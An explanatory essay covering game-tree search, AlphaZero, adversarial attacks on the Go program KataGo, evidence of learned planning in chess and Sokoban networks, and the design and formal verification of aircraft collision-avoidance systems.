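A chess program that searches only a limited number of moves ahead can mistake delaying a loss for avoiding it. Suppose it searches six moves ahead and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop on the sixth. It can give away a pawn with a threat that the opponent has to answer, which adds two moves to the line and pushes the loss of the bishop beyond the limit. The search now shows only the loss of a pawn, which is worth a third as much as a bishop, so the program gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the *horizon effect* in the 1970s. Programs now search further after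 a check, or when a player has only one sensible move, but under any fixed rule the search still stops somewhere, and delaying moves can push a loss past that point.

Other shortcuts also give up exactness. *Null-move pruning*, for example, assumes that passing would be worse than making the best available move. This is false in positions called zugzwang, where every move worsens the player's position, so programs try to recognise these positions and avoid the shortcut. Alpha-beta search is exact for the tree and scores it is given, but a practical chess program that uses it can still choose the wrong move.

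### What exhaustive search can prove

A program that can search to the end of the game doesn't need an evaluation function. Chess programs do this for endgames by working backwards. They first mark every checkmate as lost for the player to move. They then mark a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. They repeat this until no labels change, and the remaining positions are draws. The resulting tables give the best move in every chess position with up to six pieces, and in some cases seven.

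In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta used such tables to solve checkers, proving that neither player can force a win from the starting position. The tables covered all of the roughly 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and the team searched forward from the start of the game until the lines needed for the proof reached the tables.

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the proof needed only a small fraction of them. To show that one player can avoid losing, a proof needs only one good answer to each of the opponent's moves. A game of ten moves with ten choices at each would have 10 billion possible lines, but a proof for one player would need to cover only 100,000 of them.

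A program that follows the solution can't lose to any opponent, however strangely they play, provided that the code and stored tables contain no errors. Deep Blue had shown only that it could beat one player in one match. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), so nobody can solve it this way.

### AlphaZero: a neural network inside a search

Go was harder still for programs of Deep Blue's type, because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. *Learning to Play* gives this as the reason Go programs had to learn their knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human experts' moves and then improved by playing against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started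 from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee.

AlphaZero extended this method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 and +1 that predicts the result of the game. The search uses the probabilities to help choose which moves to explore, and it uses the value in place of the written evaluation function.

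The program combines the two in *Monte Carlo tree search*. It runs hundreds or thousands of simulations from the current position. In each one it picks moves until it reaches a position that isn't yet in its tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the value in the average for every move that led there. At each step it picks the move with the highest total:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a))

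- **s** is a position and **a** is a move from it.
- **Q(s,a)** is the average value of the simulations that have played *a* from *s*, from the point of view of the player to move.
- **P(s,a)** is the probability that the network gave the move.
- **N(s,a)** is the number of simulations that have played the move, or its *visits*.
- **ΣN** is the total number of visits to all moves from *s*.
- **c** is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

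The fraction is a bonus for moves that the network considers promising but the search has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits:

| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60 | 0.50 × 10 / 61 = 0.08 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 35 | 0.29 × 10 / 36 = 0.08 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.20 × 10 / 6 = 0.33 | 0.43 |
| D | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 × 10 / 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

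The program tries C, although A and B have better averages. If that simulation returns −0.40, the average for C falls to 0.02 and its total to 0.30, so the program tries B next. It won't try D until the position has had several hundred visits, because the network gave D a probability of only 1 per cent. When the simulations end, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The search also trains the network. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

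(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the result the network predicted, so the first part makes the network's predictions more accurate. *π(a)* is the share of visits that the search gave to move *a*, and *p(a)* is the probability the network gave it, so the second part moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices. A third, smaller part discourages large weights. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone. The network learns to imitate those moves, which makes the next search better.

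In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. Chess programmers objected that the match conditions, including a fixed minute for every move, handicapped Stockfish. In 2018 DeepMind reported a longer match, in which AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 and lost 6. In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network for evaluation. They later removed the written formula but kept alpha-beta search.

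AlphaZero is therefore a hybrid system. People programmed the search and the rules of the game, which the program uses to work out the position after each move and to recognise when the game is over. Training produced its judgement of unfinished positions.

Silver and colleagues also suggest that this kind of search suits a neural network because it averages evaluations, so errors can cancel. Minimax takes the highest or lowest score at each step, so one badly overrated position can decide the move. If 100 evaluations have independent errors of about 0.2, their average will typically be wrong by only 0.02. But if the network overrates all 100 positions by 0.2 for the same reason, the average will also be wrong by 0.2.

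### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is an open-source Go program by David Wu that follows AlphaZero's design and is far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and see its output, but could not see its weights. They also assumed that KataGo would not change in response to the attack. Both assumptions hold for anyone who has a copy of a finished program.

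The adversary learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during its search. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

The first adversary Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the adversary was then ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. This mistake was easy to specify, so Wang and colleagues could prevent it by adding a written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

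They then repeated the attack against KataGo with the rule in place, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually predicts with more than 99 per cent confidence that it will win, often until one move before the capture. Any competent human player would see the danger and save the ring.

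The adversary kept winning when KataGo searched more:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

These games were played without the rule about passing, but the adversary did about as well with it. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the true rates could differ from those shown by more than ten percentage points. Still, more search clearly made the attack harder but did not stop it.

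The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it is good at reaching one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, with no help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other players have since used the attack against KataGo and four other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. People could adapt the idea to a different opponent, whereas the adversary had learned to predict KataGo's replies and won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo.

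Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on positions that differed by one stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 differed sharply. This narrows down where the fault lies, but it doesn't explain how the network judges whether a group is safe.

### New attacks on the defended programs

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08 per cent of its self-play games started from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. Using a slightly different ring of stones, it won 47 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move.

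In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues retested this defence after more training and tested two others. For one, they alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds, hoping to exhaust the possible attacks. For the other, they replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on large ones.

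| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Defender's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from known attack positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| The same, to December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round's adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| The same | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
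| Vision transformer | Ring, with small groups inside | 78% | 65,536 |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones in a situation where it would normally capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives information about which moves that rule forbids, so missing input doesn't explain the mistake.

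The defences had some effect. When the nine-round defender searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, the separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81 to 4 per cent. Every defence also increased the computation needed for an attack. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack on each defended program, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train it. To a person, the rings look like minor variations that are equally easy to deal with, but networks trained to handle some of them failed on others.

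The result for the vision transformer shows that convolution alone doesn't explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program's errors in judging groups are rarely exposed when most of its opponents judge them the same way. They did not test this directly. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or changing the program while an attacker is still studying it. But finding new attacks can take much more computation than defending against them. In their nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

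These results count against the idea that a program becomes hard to exploit simply by becoming very good. Go should be a favourable case for robustness, because the legal moves are limited and training already consists of playing against an opponent. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable, and only tests in other games and settings can settle that. The results also don't show that robust Go programs are impossible, and the win rates may not apply to later versions of KataGo, whose networks have continued to train since May 2024.

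### Strong play without explicit search

Search may also matter less for playing strength than it once did. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks of up to 270 million weights on 10 million chess games. Stockfish 16 had scored the legal moves in these games, which produced 15 billion examples. The resulting player had no code for exploring future positions, but reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

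The training still relied on search, because Stockfish used it to produce the scores. Ruoss and colleagues describe their network as an approximation of Stockfish's search and report that a perfect copy is not yet possible. Because the network learns from Stockfish's searches in advance, it needs less computation for each move, but unlike Stockfish, it can't spend more time on a difficult position.

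*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives examples of a similar network making judgements that seem to require long calculation. In one position it finds the only move that draws, by setting up a *fortress*, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side cannot break. In another it finds a king march that the grandmaster Nigel Short played. These individual examples show what the network can do, but not how often it succeeds. Short's game is also famous enough that similar positions might have been in the training data.

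### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network that plays well without search code might recognise patterns that usually go with good moves, or it might work out future moves internally. Its moves alone don't settle which. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, with its search turned off. They selected difficult puzzles that have a single best line of play and that the network solves correctly, and used three methods:

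- **Activation patching.** They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different answer. They then copied the internal activity for one square from the altered run into the original run. Copying it for the destination squares of certain later moves greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct first move. The network was therefore using information about those squares to choose its first move.
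- **Ablation.** The network passes information between squares through connections whose strength it sets for each position. The researchers set a single connection to zero, one leading from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one. This had an unusually large effect on the network's preference for the correct move.
- **Probing.** They trained a *probe*, a much simpler model, to read the network's internal activity. It predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

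The probe is the weakest evidence, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Patching and ablation are stronger because they change the network and measure the effect on its choice. Together they make it hard to explain the network's play in these puzzles by pattern recognition alone.

Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that they did not describe the algorithm the network uses. They followed only one line of play, so they could not tell whether the network compares alternatives as a search does. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so it is uncertain how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

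Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the Leela network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and found evidence that it considers more than one line of play. The network's behaviour varied strongly from position to position.

Even when the network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies Jenner and colleagues' methods to "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network seems to find the correct move in its middle layers but then outputs a different one. The paper argues that look-ahead still works in these cases, but learned preferences for certain kinds of move override it. If so, finding a planning mechanism in a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

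### Plans in Sokoban

Researchers have gone further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Planning matters because a box pushed into a corner can't come out. They have mainly studied a network called DRC, which learned by reinforcement learning without any search code. It is *recurrent*, meaning it carries its internal state from one step to the next, so it can continue working on a problem over time. It solves 4.7 per cent more levels if the researchers show it the opening position ten times before it moves.

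Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes on an agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, which way the agent would later push a box. When they altered that activity to represent a different route, the agent often followed it. They also report evidence of planning in a different type of network and in an agent playing a simplified version of Pac-Man.

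*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) explains why extra time helps. The agent's plan changes over several steps, and if it moves too soon it may make a greedy push that spoils the solution. The agent sometimes paces at the start of a level, which gives the plan time to settle. The researchers also replaced the network's output stage with simple probes, and the altered agent could handle some levels unlike those in its training. This is good evidence that the probes had found the plan, since probes that relied on a coincidence in the training levels would probably have failed on the others.

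*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) comes closest to describing the algorithm. Parts of the network record, for each square, how strongly the agent tends to move in a given direction, either soon or later. Other parts extend these records from square to square, forward from a box and backward from a target, until they form a path. People can partly read this plan, although nobody wrote the procedure that produces it.

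Sokoban is an easy case for this kind of study. The network is small, the grid appears directly in its internal activity, and researchers chose the network because earlier work had suggested that it plans. The results prove that training alone can produce planning, but they don't show how common planning is in larger networks or which goals it would serve.

### What search can correct

AlphaGo Zero gives a clear measure of how much search adds to a learned network. Silver and colleagues compared the full program with a version that played the move its network rated most probable, without search. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games, the network alone scored 3,055 and the full program 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The formula is unreliable for gaps this large, but search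 clearly made the program much stronger without any change to the network's weights.

Search produces this gain by following moves to positions that are easier to judge. If a network misses a capture four moves away, its evaluation after the capture will usually be right, and the search can use that to correct the evaluation of the first move. This fails when the later evaluations share the mistake. KataGo misjudges a ring until almost the moment of capture, so most positions in its search tree repeat the error, and averaging them doesn't help. This resembles the horizon effect, except that the fault comes from training and nobody knew to look for it. The network also guides the search, so a saving move may get few visits if the network gives it a very low probability. Both problems shrink with more search, which fits the fall in the adversary's win rate from 100 to 72 per cent.

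A hand-written check could help where the error is easy to define, as it did with passing. A few lines of code can also count the empty points next to a ring of stones. But the danger usually begins many moves before the capture, and whether the ring can escape depends on how both players continue. Working that out requires more search or better judgement, and the program's search and judgement have both already failed here.

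Look-ahead inside a network gives even less assurance. When an alpha-beta program without risky shortcuts searches eight moves deep, it skips only lines that provably can't change the result at that depth. No one can yet say which lines Leela's network will consider in a new position. Testing against ordinary opponents might not expose the gaps either. Go players had used KataGo as an opponent and a teacher since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before they trained a program to look for weaknesses.

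## Aircraft collision avoidance: one task done by rules, by computed tables and by neural networks

A hidden weakness like KataGo's would matter far more in a system that keeps aircraft apart. Engineers have designed such systems in three ways. TCAS II, which all large commercial aircraft must carry, follows rules that people wrote. ACAS X, its successor, looks up its advice in tables that a computer calculated in advance. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate one of those tables in about a thousandth of the storage space.

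All three designs are meant to prevent a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### TCAS II: hand-written logic

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the development of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which began in the late 1970s after collisions between airliners. About once a second, TCAS II sends a query to the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, altitude and closing speed. It divides distance by closing speed to get a time, which is its basic measure of danger. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it warns the pilot about an intruder when this time falls to 48 seconds. At 35 seconds, it tells the pilot to climb or descend if the two aircraft are also close in altitude or soon will be.

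Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots get a quarter of a nautical mile closer each second, so they reach the 35-second threshold when they are 8.75 miles apart. If one aircraft is overtaking another by only 36 knots, they don't reach it until they are 0.35 miles apart, when a slight turn could cause a collision. TCAS therefore has a second rule, which at that altitude treats any aircraft within 1.1 miles as close enough to be a threat. Both thresholds are different in other altitude bands.

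TCAS then compares a climb with a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, with a preference for not crossing the intruder's altitude. It then picks the mildest instruction that gives enough separation. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, they exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends.

Engineers first specified this logic in pseudocode, which was hard to review. In the early 1990s Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, rewrote it as a formal specification, with tables of true-or-false conditions for each change of state. The group then used a computer to check parts of it for conflicting and missing rules, much as ONCOCIN's checker did. Engineers judge whether 35 seconds is the right threshold by simulating many encounters and comparing the number of near mid-air collisions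 with and without the system.

On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, TCAS told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to climb and the crew of a Boeing cargo aircraft to descend. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed his instruction. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. TCAS had rules for reversing its advice during an encounter, but they did not apply to the geometry of this one, and engineers later rewrote them. TCAS had grown through many such refinements. By then the FAA also expected more crowded airspace and large numbers of unmanned aircraft, some of which can't climb quickly enough to follow TCAS's advice.

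### ACAS X: a table computed from costs

The FAA's Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a complete redesign. Its engineers describe how aircraft move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out the advice. ACAS Xa is for large aircraft with pilots and advises them to climb or descend. ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns.

The description takes the form of a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts:

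- A **state** describes the situation at one moment. For turns, ACAS Xu uses the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the seconds until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice.
- An **action** is a possible piece of advice. ACAS Xu has five: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees a second).
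- The **transition probabilities** give the chance of each next state after each action. They depend only on the current state and action.
- The **cost** is a number for each state and action, very high for a collision and low for an alert.

*Dynamic programming* solves the problem by working backwards from the end of the encounter, much as chess programs build endgame tables. At each state it calculates the expected total cost *Q* of each action with the *Bellman update*:

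Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here *c(s, a)* is the immediate cost of action *a* in state *s*, and *P(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that state *s′* comes next. The last term is the cost of the best action available in *s′*. The update averages over all possible next states, whereas minimax assumes an opponent who picks the worst reply.

A small example with invented numbers has two states, "conflict" and "clear". A collision carries a penalty of 100 and occurs if the aircraft are in conflict when time runs out. Turning carries a penalty of 10 and waiting carries none. If the aircraft are in conflict, waiting resolves it 50 per cent of the time, because the intruder may turn away, and turning resolves it 90 per cent of the time. If they are clear, the chance of returning to conflict is 2 per cent after waiting and 1 per cent after turning.

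| Steps left | State | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of turning | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conflict | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20 | Turn |
| 1 | Clear | 0.02 × 100 = 2 | 10 + 0.01 × 100 = 11 | Wait |
| 2 | Conflict | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 | 10 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 13.8 | Wait |
| 2 | Clear | 0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.36 | 10 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 2 = 12.18 | Wait |

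The rows for two steps use the lowest costs from the rows for one step. With two steps left, it is better to wait even in a conflict, because the conflict may clear and there is still time to turn. This advice comes from the calculation, without anyone having written a rule about waiting. If the designers double the cost of a collision to 200, waiting with two steps left costs 17 and turning costs 16.6, so the advice changes to an immediate turn.

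Sensors don't measure the state exactly, so ACAS Xu weights each state's costs by its probability. In the example, with one step left, turning is better once the chance of a conflict exceeds about 23 per cent.

A mistake in such a table usually comes from the model used to compute it. The model's probabilities may not match how pilots behave, or the penalties it assigns to outcomes may not reflect what people want. The table also divides distances, angles and speeds into a grid, and an aircraft between grid points gets the advice for the nearest point.

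### A proof about the advice

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out the positions from which ACAS X's advice is safe, and proved the result with a theorem prover. "Hybrid" here means the model combines discrete decisions with continuous motion, and does not refer to machine learning.

Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives the advice to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, which is 25 feet a second. It must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, until it reaches that rate. The minimum height it gains in *t* seconds, once it has reached the rate, is:

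25t − 25² / (2 × 8.05)

After 10 seconds the aircraft has climbed about 211 feet. An intruder flying level 50 feet above the aircraft's starting altitude will then be about 161 feet below the aircraft, outside the 100-foot limit. If the intruder starts 150 feet higher, the climb brings the two dangerously close. Repeating this calculation for every starting speed and every kind of advice gives a map of safe positions.

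ACAS X can change its advice during an encounter, so a position may be acceptable even if following the first instruction to the end would cause a collision. Jeannin and colleagues call a position *safeable* if a stronger or opposite instruction given later can still prevent the collision.

They then compared these regions with the real system. In a conference paper on the same work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, they discuss cases where their theorem conflicted with the advice of the version they examined. Such conflicts can occur even if the computer solved the decision process correctly. The table minimises an average penalty, so its advice may allow a small risk to avoid many needless alerts, while the theorem must hold in every case its assumptions allow.

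### Compressing the table into neural networks

The full calculation of ACAS Xu's table for turns produces hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers then remove grid points where the values change smoothly, which leaves 120 million states with five scores each, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per score. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) that modern computers could easily hold this, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. Older certified hardware would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes.

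In a first attempt in 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained one network of about 600,000 weights to reproduce the scores (*Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Small errors in the scores can change the advice. If the table scores a left turn 10.0 and a right turn 10.2, and lower is better, a network that is wrong by 0.2 on each may rank the right turn first. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily when they made the best action look worse or another action look better. The network then matched 90 to 94 per cent of the table's turning advice, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under an ordinary penalty.

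They put the network and the table through the same 1.5 million simulated encounters, weighted by how likely each is in real airspace:

| Outcome | Table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1.55 in 10,000 | 1.27 in 10,000 |
| Any alert | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Advice changes direction | 0.74% | 0.69% |

The neural network had a lower rate of near collisions than the table it was trained to copy. Julian, Lopez and colleagues attribute this to the network's output, which varies smoothly instead of jumping between grid points. In one encounter, the network advised a turn slightly earlier than the table did, and the aircraft passed safely in front of the intruder. They also warn that their encounters were mostly near misses. If every encounter counted equally, the rates would amount to about 232 near collisions for the table and 191 for the network, so the comparison depends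 on a few hundred rare events.

Running the single network took much longer than looking up a number in the table. The 2018 design replaced it with several small networks. The version that later researchers studied has 45, one for each combination of five possible values for the previous advice and nine for the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and has six layers of 50 units, with 13,305 weights. The 45 networks have about 599,000 weights in total, which take up 2.4 megabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen also tried decision trees, but even at 100 megabytes, the trees gave a different best action from the table in more than 6 per cent of states.

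These networks are a research proposal, and they compress an early prototype of ACAS Xu. The standardised system uses tables.

The neural networks are also an unusual case of machine learning, because their training data cover the whole grid and the correct answer for each grid point is known. Errors can therefore come from copying the table imperfectly or from what the network does between grid points, but not from a kind of encounter that the table leaves out.

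### What Reluplex proved

Simulations test a finite number of inputs, while the networks accept any distance, angle or speed in their range. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that could prove statements about every input in a region.

Each unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

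ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Fixing each unit as either on (positive) or off (zero) turns the network into a set of linear equations. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can then determine whether any input in the region gives a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, a number with 91 digits.

Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by letting a unit's input and output disagree for a while. Consider a network with one input *x* and two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose sum is the output. To look for an input between −1 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex can proceed as follows:

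1. It starts with every value at 0. The output is too low, so it raises the output to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two units, so it sets the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so it raises the unit's input to 0.5.
4. The unit's input is *x*, so *x* becomes 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and correctly gives 0. Every constraint holds, and *x* = 0.5 is an answer.

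When Reluplex checks whether the output can reach 1.5, repairs like these never succeed, so after several attempts it splits the problem into two cases. If the first unit is on, *x* is positive and the output is *x*, which is at most 1. If it is off, the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1. The output stays below 1.5 in both cases, which proves that no input can make it reach 1.5. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units often settled all the others.

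Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. For each one, Reluplex searched for an input that would break it:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst action | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
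| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the network advises a turn | 42 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or gives "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

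The other four properties, each checked for one network and one region, all held. Katz and colleagues judged the second result acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The last failure listed was a real disagreement with the original lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Checking the first property for the 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

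Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been too slow. They monitored the rounding error but acknowledge that, because of rounding, their results are not strictly guaranteed.

The properties came from people's ideas of sensible behaviour. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) instead took them from Jeannin's safeable regions. The researchers trained nine networks on a simplified vertical system and used Reluplex to check whether any gave advice that was not safeable when safeable advice existed. Reluplex found such advice in 3,957 of 42,032 small regions, or 9.4 per cent, most often where the network gave "clear of conflict". Some of these cases may be harmless, because the researchers had to enlarge the unsafe regions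 slightly to give them straight edges. But the networks had looked like accurate copies of their table when plotted.

### Why verification is hard in the worst case

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, here by running the network on a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a method that always finds a solution quickly. Such a method would also solve every other NP-complete problem quickly.

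For the second half, they showed how to turn a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". It asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write true as 1 and false as 0, and compute "not C" as 1 − C. If the three parts of a clause have values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU can test the clause:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

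If all three are false, *y* is 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more are true, the maximum is 0 and *y* is 1. The network adds the results for all *n* clauses, and the total can reach *n* only if every clause is true at once. A few more units keep each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any ReLU network can produce a given output could therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

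This result concerns the worst case, so a verifier can still handle particular networks well, as Reluplex did. But a method that works quickly on every network is unlikely to exist, and verification may take seconds for one network and never finish for another of the same size.

### Single decisions and whole flights

Reluplex checked *open-loop* properties, which concern one output for one input. Checking whether the aircraft stay apart requires a *closed-loop* analysis, because each turn changes the next input.

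The property about an approaching intruder covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. They close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so at the same altitude they meet in less than a second. Even the strongest turn moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. The network can satisfy the property in every such case and the aircraft can still nearly collide every time, because the turn should have begun much earlier.

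Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Each encounter starts outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, about 10 nautical miles.

Bak and Tran round the positions, speeds and heading before passing them to a network, so there are finitely many inputs and a computer can run the network on each one instead of reasoning about its weights. They divide all near collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program works backwards, calculating where the aircraft were one second earlier and keeping only the positions in which the network would have given the advice that led to the near collision. It repeats this until no earlier position remains, which rules out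 that group, or until it reaches a valid starting position, which means it has found a near collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran then replay that near collision without rounding.

They usually found a collision within a minute, and the replays confirmed collisions in the original system. In one, the network advises a turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to avoid the collision. In another, the intruder comes from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks turn the aircraft back. In a third, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the number for its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

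Random simulation is poor at finding such cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at a constant relative altitude and found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. Nearly all involved a slow aircraft and a very fast intruder, and the slowest intruder in these collisions flew at 928 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 feet per second. When the relative altitude was also changing, the average fell to 0.07 collisions per 1.5 million simulations, so most batches of that size would have found none.

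The method can also prove that, if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system avoids every collision under the same assumptions. But even the low end of that range is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the proof does not cover the networks without rounding.

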